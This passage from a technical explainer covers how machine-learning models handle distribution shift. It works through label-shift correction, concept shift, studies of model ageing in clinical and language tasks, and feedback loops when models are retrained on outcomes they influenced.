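Precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, has fallen from two in three to little more than one in four, because true alarms have fallen by 80 percent while false alarms have slightly increased. Accuracy has risen because the model is better at recognising healthy patients than ill ones, and there are now more healthy patients. An operator who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved, while doctors would find that most of its alarms were false.

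The model's probabilities become wrong too. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 60 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 60 percent chance of illness are in fact ill. After label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities:

$$P_t(y\mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,P_0(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,P_0(y'\mid x)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{P_t(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The weight for illness is 0.2 (0.02/0.10) and the weight for health is about 1.09 (0.98/0.90), so a score of 60 percent now corresponds to about a 22 percent probability of illness. A doctor who wants to flag only patients who are more likely ill than not would need to raise the threshold from 50 to about 84 percent. The model still ranks patients in the same order and does not need retraining.

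This correction requires the new prevalence, which the operator may not know. Lipton and colleagues describe a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5 percent of patients. The clinic cannot take 5 percent as the new prevalence, because some alarms are false and the model misses some cases.

Their solution uses the model's confusion matrix $C$, a table of how often each prediction occurred together with each true outcome in labelled data from the old period. If $\mu$ lists the share of each prediction in the new data and $w$ lists the weights $w(y)$, then under label shift

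$$\mu = C\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{w} = C^{-1}\mu$$

With two outcomes, this reduces to a short formula for the new prevalence:

$$\hat{P}_t(\text{ill}) = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

In the worked example, the model now flags 6.7 percent of patients (670 of 10,000). Subtracting the false alarm rate of 5 percent leaves 1.7 percent, and dividing by 0.85 gives the true prevalence of 2 percent. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible.

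The denominator is zero if the model flags ill and healthy patients equally often, and if the model barely separates the two groups, the method magnifies random fluctuations in the data. Even with the good model in the example and 1,000 new patients, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a true prevalence of 2 percent could be estimated as almost zero or almost 4 percent. The method also requires that every outcome in the new data occurred in the old data, so it cannot estimate the frequency of a new disease.

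If $P(x\mid y)$ has changed, the method gives a wrong answer with no warning. Suppose prevalence is 2 percent, but a new scanner has raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 8 percent. The model now flags 9.6 percent of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of about 5.5 percent.

The confusion matrix also ignores how confident each prediction was. An older method uses the predicted probabilities. It starts with the old label frequencies, corrects every prediction by Bayes' rule, averages the corrected predictions to get new label frequencies, and repeats this until the frequencies settle. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that its mean squared error can be between a tenth and a half of the confusion-matrix method's. However, it needs calibrated probabilities, and neural networks often give uncalibrated ones unless developers adjust them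 after training. In a simple two-class example, Garg and colleagues show that miscalibration causes an error that grows with the size of the shift.

### Concept shift: when right answers become wrong

Under concept shift, even a model that learned the old relation perfectly starts to make mistakes. A few old mistakes may also become correct by chance. If a spam filter misjudges 5 percent of messages and the right answer then reverses for a random tenth of all messages, the error rate rises to 14 percent rather than 15. More data from the old period will not help, because it contains the old answers. The operator could in principle weight old examples by $P_t(x,y)/P_0(x,y)$, but calculating that ratio requires new outcomes.

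New inputs alone cannot replace them. In the earlier newsletter example, imagine one world where readers have tired of the newsletter and another where they still want it. The same messages arrive in the same proportions in both worlds, so $P(x)$ is identical, and the filter gives every message the same score. Yet its error rate is 15 percent in the first world and 5 percent in the second. Any estimate of the error rate based only on the messages and scores would be the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

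Collecting more messages does not help, because additional unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but cannot show which outcomes go with those inputs (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with points on a plane, where no amount of unlabelled data can determine whether a classifier should use the horizontal or the vertical coordinate.

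Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out from old labelled data and new inputs only if these determine the new $P(y\mid x)$ uniquely. The covariate shift and label shift assumptions both meet this condition, but they can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

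Suppose the model in the prevalence example flags every patient who has a cough and uses no other information. The share of patients with a cough then falls from 13.5 to 6.7 percent. If this is label shift, prevalence is now 2 percent and precision has fallen to 26.9 percent. If it is covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to be ill as before, so precision is still 66.7 percent and prevalence is about 5.5 percent. Label shift seems more plausible because the disease causes the cough. But a winter with few ordinary colds would also make patients without the disease cough less, which would violate the label-shift assumption.

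Some methods nevertheless predict accuracy well without new labels. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the model's old error rate. The share of new examples below that threshold is their estimate of the new error rate. On standard image and text datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method would still give the same estimate in both newsletter worlds. It probably did well largely because of the kind of data it was tested on. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label different pictures consistently. In tables of records about people, changes in $P(y\mid x)$ are common, because important variables are missing.

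### Sudden, gradual, recurring and seasonal shift

Each kind of shift can follow different patterns over time, and the pattern affects which old data are still useful. In a sudden shift, one distribution replaces another at a particular moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals. Retraining a model on data from before that moment may lead to wrong predictions, even if the data are plentiful.

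A gradual shift can be a slow change in every case, such as patients getting older. It can also be a growing mixture of old and new:

$$P_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,P_0 + \alpha_t\,P_1$$

Here $P_1$ is the new distribution and $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1. If hospitals adopt a new treatment one after another, the shift is sudden at each hospital but gradual in the national average. A national model retrained halfway through would learn a compromise that fits neither the hospitals that have adopted the treatment nor those that haven't, unless its inputs include which treatment the patient received.

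In a recurring shift, an earlier distribution returns, though not necessarily on a schedule. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, name economic cycles as one cause of change in credit risk. A lender may therefore need its data from the last recession when the next one comes. Seasonal shift recurs at fixed intervals, so it is usually best to compare this January's data with last January's. With only a few months of data, a seasonal shift is easy to mistake for a trend. If the prevalence of a disease rises from 2 percent in August to 10 percent in January, a straight line through those points predicts 18 percent in June, although the true figure may be close to 2 percent again.

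### Hard cases for the definitions

The same change can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which variables the records include. Suppose that, among patients with a chronic cough, 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers have a lung disease. At first half of these patients smoke, so 11 percent of them have the disease. After a smoking ban only a tenth smoke, so 3.8 percent have it. If the records include smoking, this is covariate shift, because the risk for smokers and for non-smokers is the same as before. If the records contain only the cough, this is concept shift, because the same input now has a different probability of disease. Importance weighting would correct the estimate only if the records included smoking.

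*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) studies unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When such a variable changes, $P(x)$, $P(y)$, $P(x\mid y)$ and $P(y\mid x)$ can all change at once. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every group, but a model fitted to all the groups together predicted that it would fall as the input rose. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the unrecorded one improved predictions on new groups, even though the added variable did not cause the outcome.

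Faulty data processing, like a hidden variable, can produce what looks like concept shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used data from a music streaming service to predict which users would cancel. In one simulation, the share of inactive users really grew. In another, a failure to match users with their activity records set the recorded activity of half of them to zero. Those users were still as active as before, so a recorded zero no longer meant the same risk of cancelling, although the relation between real activity and cancellation was unchanged.

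Leest and colleagues then used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. When users' behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. After the matching failure, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change. The fix in that case is to repair the matching rather than retrain the model.

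Questions about events after a language model's training data end are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks who the prime minister is, and the office has changed hands since the data were collected. If the input is only the question, the same input now has a different right answer, which is concept shift. If the input also includes today's date, the relation between input and answer may be constant, since the right answer for any given date never changes. The dates have shifted instead, which is covariate shift without overlap, because no training example has a date that late. Importance weighting fails under either description. Treating the change as label shift does not help either if the new prime minister's name never appeared as an answer in the training data.

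The classification changes again if the system can search the web. When it retrieves a page that names the new prime minister, the model's input contains the answer, so the task is to find a name in a text. The training data probably included many examples of that task, so a fixed model can answer correctly about an event after its training.

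## How much accuracy fixed models lose as they age

Deployed models rely on patterns from their training, even when they can search the web, so they usually get worse as the data shift. Researchers often call this ageing. A model's age is the time since its training data end. How quickly accuracy falls depends heavily on the task, the type of model and how researchers measure the decline, so operators cannot easily decide in advance when to retrain.

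### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age on 32 datasets. Fifteen cover departure delays at US airports, 11 cover share prices, four cover waiting times at one hospital's outpatient facilities, and two cover temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four types of model on each dataset: a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting), and a neural network. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. Each simulation trained the model on the year of data before a random launch date and tested it on data from a random number of days after that date.

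They divided the error at each age by the error at launch:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is the launch date, $\Delta$ is the model's age, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. How severe that loss is depends on how accurate the model was at launch, when the models explained between 70 and 90 percent of the variation in the outcome. If the variation stays the same, doubling the error lowers the share explained from 90 to 80 percent, or from 70 to 40 percent.

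Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91 percent of the model-dataset pairs they tested. Often the error rose slowly, but in other cases it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed but the spread grew, so two models of the same age could differ greatly in accuracy depending on their launch dates. Some errors also rose and fell once a year, even at airports and clinics where the outcomes showed no visible seasonal pattern.

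The 91 percent is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. A later analysis in the same paper treats a model as accurate until its error doubles, but the paper doesn't link that limit to the 91 percent. The 32 datasets are also less varied than their number suggests, since 26 cover airports or shares, and datasets from the same field reflect many of the same storms or market movements. The figure is good evidence that ageing is common with data of this kind, but it does not estimate the proportion of all deployed models that age.

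### Is ageing separate from data shift?

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from shifts in the data, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. They found that models degraded even though they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome and chosen launch dates at random. They also found that two models could age very differently on the same data.

The first argument is weak, because excluding abrupt changes in the outcome does not exclude concept shift. Suppose morning flights are 10 minutes late on average and evening flights 20, and a year later the two averages have swapped. With equal numbers of each, the average delay is 15 minutes in both years, and a chart of all delays looks the same. A model that learned the old pattern is now off by 10 minutes for typical morning and evening flights. Vela and colleagues may have seen something like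 this. When they retrained a waiting-time model on successive three-month windows, the effects of patients' age and sex changed in size and sometimes reversed. Noisy estimates can cause such reversals, but concept shift would cause them too.

Choosing launch dates at random does not remove distribution shift, because every simulation still compares data from two different times. More fundamentally, a fixed model's expected loss can change only if the data change. If its error keeps rising, either the data have shifted or the test at launch was too favourable.

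The comparison between models is more convincing, but it supports a narrower claim. A random forest predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest it was trained on. If the price keeps climbing, the forest's error grows every month, while a linear regression can follow the trend. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the size of the shift, and an operator who monitors only the data could retrain a model that is still accurate or keep one that has failed.

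### Language tasks: a worse model or a better replacement?

In an early study, *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one language model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested how well both models predicted other articles from those two years by measuring perplexity, which is 20 if a model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. The older model's perplexity was 6 to 16 percent higher, depending on the collection of texts, and the gap widened over the two years. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle.

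The older model had particular trouble predicting words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". Its perplexity was about 695 when such a word first appeared in an article, but only 76 the second time if the first occurrence was still in its context. Even a model with outdated weights could therefore use a new word that had appeared earlier in the text.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, found very different rates of loss across eight practical tasks. They kept the test period the same, varied the period of the training data, and calculated how many points of F1 a model lost for each step in time between the two. The loss was 7.72 points a year for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, but 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Models also lost accuracy on data older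 than their training data, and one trained on tweets from 2020 did badly on tweets from 2015. The loss depended on the distance between the two periods in either direction, though operators encounter only the loss from ageing.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, object that a design with a fixed test period cannot show whether a model has deteriorated. It shows only that a model with newer training data would do better, which can be true even if the old model has improved. To separate the two, researchers need at least three scores. The first two rows below come from Luu and colleagues and the other three from Agarwal and Nenkova, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

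| Task | Old model, early test | Old model, late test | Newer model, late test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a tweeting politician, 2015 and 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Type of technical term in research abstracts, 1980–99 and 2010–16 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Names in tweets, 2015 and 2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Negative product reviews, 2004–06 and 2016–18 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of a newspaper article, 1990–92 and 2002–04 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

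Users of the old model would notice the difference between the first two scores, while the operator would gain the difference between the last two by training on newer data. Newer data helped in every row, but for names in tweets and product reviews, the old model did better on the late test than on the early one. A study with only the late test would have shown a loss in both cases.

However, Luu and colleagues fixed the test period because test data from different years may not be equally difficult. Some of the old model's 43-point loss on politicians' tweets probably reflects harder tweets, since even the newer model scored 13 points less on the tweets of 2020 than the old one had on those of 2015. In the test on names, the tweets of 2019 were probably easier than those of 2018, because every version of the model scored 78 to 80 on the 2019 tweets and only about 68 or 69 on the 2018 ones,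 whichever year its training data came from.

Agarwal and Nenkova also found that pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of general text, can protect against ageing. A network without it scored 21.8 on names in the early tweets and 10.1 in the late ones. However, they chose only tasks where the right answer does not depend on the date, which excludes the many questions about current facts that chatbots receive.

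### Current language models and the effect of search

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from news articles published between 2020 and 2024 and tested eight language models on them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question asked for the outcome of an event as if it had not happened yet. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 percent at the start of the period to 50.7 percent at the end, about as good as guessing. On questions with four options, it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 percent.

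Not all of this loss is due to ageing. The models had probably read about the events of 2020 in training, so questions about that year mostly tested memory. Most of the models had to predict the answers to questions about late 2024, and predicting is harder than remembering even for a brand-new model. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals to predict as wrong answers, which pushed two of the models below 50 percent on the true-or-false questions.

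The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy drops sharply at the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end, as it should if missing news were the whole explanation. On four-option questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percent a year before its cutoff and 19 percent a year after it, but on true-or-false questions it fell faster before the cutoff than after. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, also found a gradual decline. They wrote 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed, and offered both the old and the new recommendation as options. Models chose the right answer less often for more recent guidelines, even those that had appeared well before the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines are rarer in the training data because fewer texts have cited them yet, which would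 mean that a model is already partly out of date at its cutoff.

*LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that a single model can have several partial knowledge cutoffs, probably because developers add knowledge at different stages of training. The measured cutoffs can differ from the dates that providers declare by months or even years, so two models with the same declared cutoff may have quite different knowledge.

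Whether a decline appears can depend on the style of the questions and the type of text. For *Test of Time* (2025), a language model wrote questions from scientific papers published over 26 months, and eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. A decline did appear with fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, found that models got worse at predicting new BBC articles but not new Wikipedia articles. About 98 percent of the Wikipedia sample described historical matters, so little of its content was new. In the same study, stronger models tended to decline faster, perhaps because they had more recent knowledge to lose.

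Search makes the largest difference for facts that have changed since training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including football transfers, new chief executives and revised drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, answered 23 percent of the open questions correctly. With search, it and six configurations of openly available models got 86 to 95 percent right, excluding questions they declined to answer.

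The remaining errors often came from careless reading. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. Across all seven configurations, 6.4 percent of answers were outdated when the model had read only search previews, compared with 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. This alone does not prove that opening pages helps, since models may skip them on particular kinds of question. In a more persuasive, direct test, one model accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page.

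Search helped much less with the medical guidelines. One research tool raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7 to 85.3 percent, but another lowered it to 76.6, and GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed with either. The models already answered most of these questions correctly without search, which left less room for improvement. Guan and colleagues also describe a case where a tool found the right guideline along with documents that contradicted it, and the model chose wrongly.

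Some of the decline may come from outdated background knowledge rather than missing facts. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90 percent, but most models still did slightly worse on later articles. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested this more directly by training six small models further on newer text, then asking them about events from after that text ended. Five of the six improved, and the average gain was 0.028 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. The models could not have read about the events, so newer background knowledge may have helped them guess. But the gain is small, and extra training on text of any date might have produced part of it.

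### Clinical models

How much a clinical model appears to decline with age depends on which aspect of its performance researchers check. A common measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the event than to a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the model's calibration gets worse.

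EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, came to overestimate risk much more as it aged, although it still ranked patients by risk about as well. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its results on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC, which measures that ranking, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By the end it predicted 7.6 percent, almost three times the actual rate of 2.8 percent. Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also increasingly overestimated risk from 2003 to 2012, while their AUC stayed at about 0.75.

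Both the inputs to EuroSCORE and their relation to the outcome changed. Patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the average predicted risk rose. Meanwhile, the actual risk for a patient with given characteristics fell, probably because care improved. Label shift alone cannot explain these figures, because if deaths had simply become rarer, fewer patients would have resembled those who die, and the average prediction would have fallen.

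A recent study in two US hospital systems, Mass General Brigham and Duke, measured ageing by the AUC. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, built models that predict whether a patient with a mental-health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. Their records covered a change in the national system of diagnosis codes and the start of the pandemic. They compared each model with one trained $\Delta$ years later, on the same test year $t$, and averaged over the available years:

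$$A(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{t=\Delta+1}^{T}\frac{\text{AUC}_t-\text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\text{AUC}_t-0.5}$$

$\text{AUC}_t$ is the new model's score and $\text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}$ is the old model's. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the formula gives the share of the new model's advantage over chance that the old model lacks. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.74, the loss is 20 percent (0.06/0.30).

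At Mass General Brigham, the average loss of accuracy over eight years ranged from 5 to 18 percent for the methods with exact published figures. The study's own method, ADAPT, looks for a model that would still work if the future resembled some plausible mixture of past and present years. It lost 2.6 percent after two years and 7.7 percent after eight, compared with 5.1 and 12.1 percent for a model trained on all past records together. Among patients at Duke, ADAPT's two-year loss was almost the same, but the eight-year loss of another method, TransGLM, was 25 percent instead of 18.

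The model that loses the least accuracy is not necessarily the best. A very cautious method called Maximin lost only 5.2 percent in eight years, but it started lower, with an average AUC of 0.730 when the training and test data came from the same year, compared with 0.815 for ADAPT.

Agarwal and Nenkova's objection applies to this measure too, because it compares old models with new ones. On patients from 2020, ADAPT models up to ten years old scored between 0.862 and 0.909. New ADAPT models averaged 0.815 across all the years, so patients in 2020 may have been easier to rank. The old models were worse than a replacement would have been, but they may not have got worse since launch. Xiong and colleagues also cite Vela and colleagues, among others, for the claim that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years, but the hospital data in Vela and colleagues' study concern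 waiting times, not illness.

Averages can also hide a severe decline in a small group of patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes this problem and reports that hospitals often check only average performance, by hand and at irregular intervals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a statistical method for finding the groups for which performance declines most. Both papers give operators reason to look for such declines, but neither of these points shows how common they are. In tests of language models by Walters and colleagues, openly available models that read only the previews gave outdated answers to 20 percent of questions about sport, three times the overall rate across subjects and models.

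### What a model's age can predict

These studies use the word ageing for several different comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures | What can mislead | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on early and late data | Change that users would notice | Late data may be easier or harder | Vela; Van Calster; Agarwal and Nenkova |
| Old and new models on the same late data | Benefit of newer training data | The old model may not have got worse | Lazaridou; Luu; Xiong |
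| One model on questions about different dates | Gaps in recent knowledge | Memory and prediction differ in difficulty | Dai; Guan |
| One model with and without search | How far new information makes up for age | The model may not read what it finds | Walters; Guan |

Models commonly lose accuracy under all of these comparisons, but the speed varies too much for age alone to be a useful guide. Among the tasks that Luu and colleagues tested, the fastest yearly loss was about 30 times the slowest. For the suicide-risk models, the training method alone changed the eight-year loss by a factor of more than three. Sudden events can also change how a model behaves. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43 percent in the first months of the pandemic until its operators temporarily switched it off. Even a model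 trained in January 2020 would have been only a few months old at the time, so its age would not have been a reason to expect problems.

An operator with several years of records can estimate before launch how fast a model will lose accuracy, as Vela and colleagues recommend. The operator trains versions of the model using only the data available at several past dates, tests each version on the years that followed, and compares it with a newly trained model. Suppose that models lose 1 point of accuracy in their first year and 6 in their second, and that new models do equally well in every year. Retraining once a year would then avoid most of the loss. The estimate holds only if future shifts resemble past ones, and it assumes that the operator can still collect reliable outcomes once the model is in use.

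## Retraining on outcomes that the model has influenced

Reliable outcome data are hard to collect when the model affects the outcomes. A bank that charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky makes it harder for them to repay. A hospital that treats the patients its model flags prevents some of the deaths the model predicted. If the developers retrain on these outcomes, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one, and the model's behaviour can keep changing over many rounds of retraining even if nothing else changes.

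### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues founded the theory of performative prediction in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the work since then. The theory's central concept is the distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that an operator will encounter after deploying a model with weights $\theta$. Operators rarely know the whole map, because they see data only from the models they have deployed.

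In repeated retraining, the operator deploys a model, collects the data that it induces, fits the best model to those data, and deploys that one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is an example, meaning an input with its outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself induce:

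$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

In the second formula, $\theta$ determines both the predictions and the data. An operator can check that a model is stable using only the data that the model induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check that it is optimal, the operator would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that the alternative would induce.

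Repeated retraining can move a model's predictions far from where they started. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme example, that a bank assigns all its applicants the same predicted risk of default, $p$, and charges more interest the higher $p$ is. If the bank predicted no risk, 10 percent would default, and each percentage point added to $p$ adds 0.8 points to the true rate. The bank first predicts 10 percent and finds that 18 percent default. It retrains, predicts 18 percent, and finds that 24.4 percent default. The predictions climb towards 50 percent, where the default rate would match the prediction and retraining would no longer change it.

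This stable model is the worst one possible. If the loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), it averages 0.25 at the stable point. Predicting zero would give an average loss of 0.10, because 90 percent of borrowers would then repay. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even where retraining reliably converges. The bank would see no warning, because the gap between predicted and actual default rates shrinks with every round.

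A prediction of 100 percent also has a loss of 0.10, because the interest would then cause 90 percent of borrowers to default. The bank therefore has two optimal models, which are equally good only in terms of prediction error. Performative optimality favours models that make people predictable, whether or not the predictable outcome is good for them.

### When retraining converges

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, restate the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model:

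$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit. $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and $\beta$ measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss and so shift the best fit. Retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak compared with how strongly the data determine the model. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\mu$. For a single predicted number and squared error, $\mu$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The bank's $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, and its distance from 50 percent shrinks by a fifth each round.

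The theorem assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks do not have as a function of their weights. It also gives no guarantee if the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up that case and works with the predictions rather than the weights. His main example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video, then displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. He assumes that the average outcome for a video $x$ has two parts:

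$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x] = a\,f^*(x) + b\,f_t(x)$$

The stable signal $f^*(x)$ does not depend on the model and might represent the quality of the video. The current prediction is $f_t(x)$, and $b$ is the strength of its influence. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome, so with enough data the retrained model predicts exactly that average:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = a\,f^*(x) + b\,f_t(x)$$

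A video's prominence also changes how often it appears in the data, but this does not alter the result, because the best prediction for a video depends only on the average among its own viewers, as long as someone still watches it.

Suppose that $a = 1$, the signal is 10 minutes, and the first model predicts 10 minutes:

| Influence $b$ | First model | After one retraining | After two | After three | Long run |
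|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Climbs towards 20 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | Oscillates towards 6.67 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | Grows without limit |

A positive $b$ means prominence makes people watch longer. A negative $b$ could arise if the platform pushes highly rated videos to a wider audience that is less interested in them. The stable prediction is $a f^*/(1-b)$, and retraining reaches it from any starting point only if $b$ lies between −1 and 1. With $b = 1.1$ the formula gives −100 minutes, which is meaningless because watch time can't be negative, and every round of retraining moves the prediction further from that value.

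At $b = 0.5$ the stable model is perfectly accurate, since it predicts 20 minutes and people watch for 20. But half of those minutes are due to the prediction. Anyone who used the 20 minutes as a measure of the video's quality would overestimate it by a factor of two, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the error.

Retraining converges more easily when the model influences only part of the data. Lee and Zrnic treat the data as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is unaffected by the model, which relaxes the condition to $\varepsilon<\mu/\big((1-\alpha)\beta\big)$. Suppose half of the viewing comes from search and outside links, and these viewers watch for 10 minutes on average. The effective $b$ falls from 1.1 to 0.55, and the predictions converge to about 22.2 minutes. But if the outside viewers start watching for 12 minutes, the stable prediction rises to 24.4, and the model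 approaches it only over several rounds. If the outside world changes quickly, the stable prediction moves again before retraining on the latest data can reach it.

### What regularisation distorts, and how three models reveal the feedback

Developers can also restore convergence by regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that they normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt adds $\delta f(x)^2$ to the squared error. This divides each new prediction by $1+\delta$:

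$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{a\,f^*(x) + b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

Retraining now converges if the size of $b$ is less than $1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the model's influence is. With $b = 1.1$ and $\delta = 1$, the predictions go from 10 to 10.5 and 10.8 and approach 11.1 minutes. But viewers of that video then watch for 22.2 minutes, twice the prediction. The prediction for a video with a signal of 5 minutes approaches 5.6, which is also half the true figure, so the order and ratio of the two videos are still right. The error would not matter to a platform that only ranks videos, but it would matter to one that sells advertising by the minute.

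Even the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if $b$ is the same for every video. Hardt also gives the formula for influence that varies between videos, which shows that the ranking can reverse. Suppose video A has a signal of 10 and an influence of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 8 and an influence of 1.1. With $\delta = 1$, A settles at 5.6 minutes and B at 8.9, so the worse video ranks first because it gains more from being promoted.

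A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches the signal's ranking for any positive $b$, again if $b$ is uniform. If clicks depend 90 percent on display and 10 percent on quality, his bound on the remaining error shrinks by a tenth each round, so the bound takes about 22 rounds to fall by 90 percent.

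Three successive models are enough to reveal $b$, because each change in the prediction is the previous change multiplied by $b/(1+\delta)$. Without regularisation,

$$b = \frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}$$

In the first row of the table, this ratio is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The signal is then 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes, so the developers can skip the remaining rounds and deploy the stable prediction of 20 minutes.

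The method fails if the world changes between retrainings. Suppose the signal rises from 10 to 11 minutes just before the second retraining. The third model then predicts 18.5 minutes instead of 17.5, so the formula gives an influence of 0.7, a signal of 8 minutes and a stable prediction of 26.7 minutes, when the true values are 0.5, 11 and 22. The developers would conclude that the video had got worse when it had improved. Hardt states this limit, which is serious for a platform where tastes change every month.

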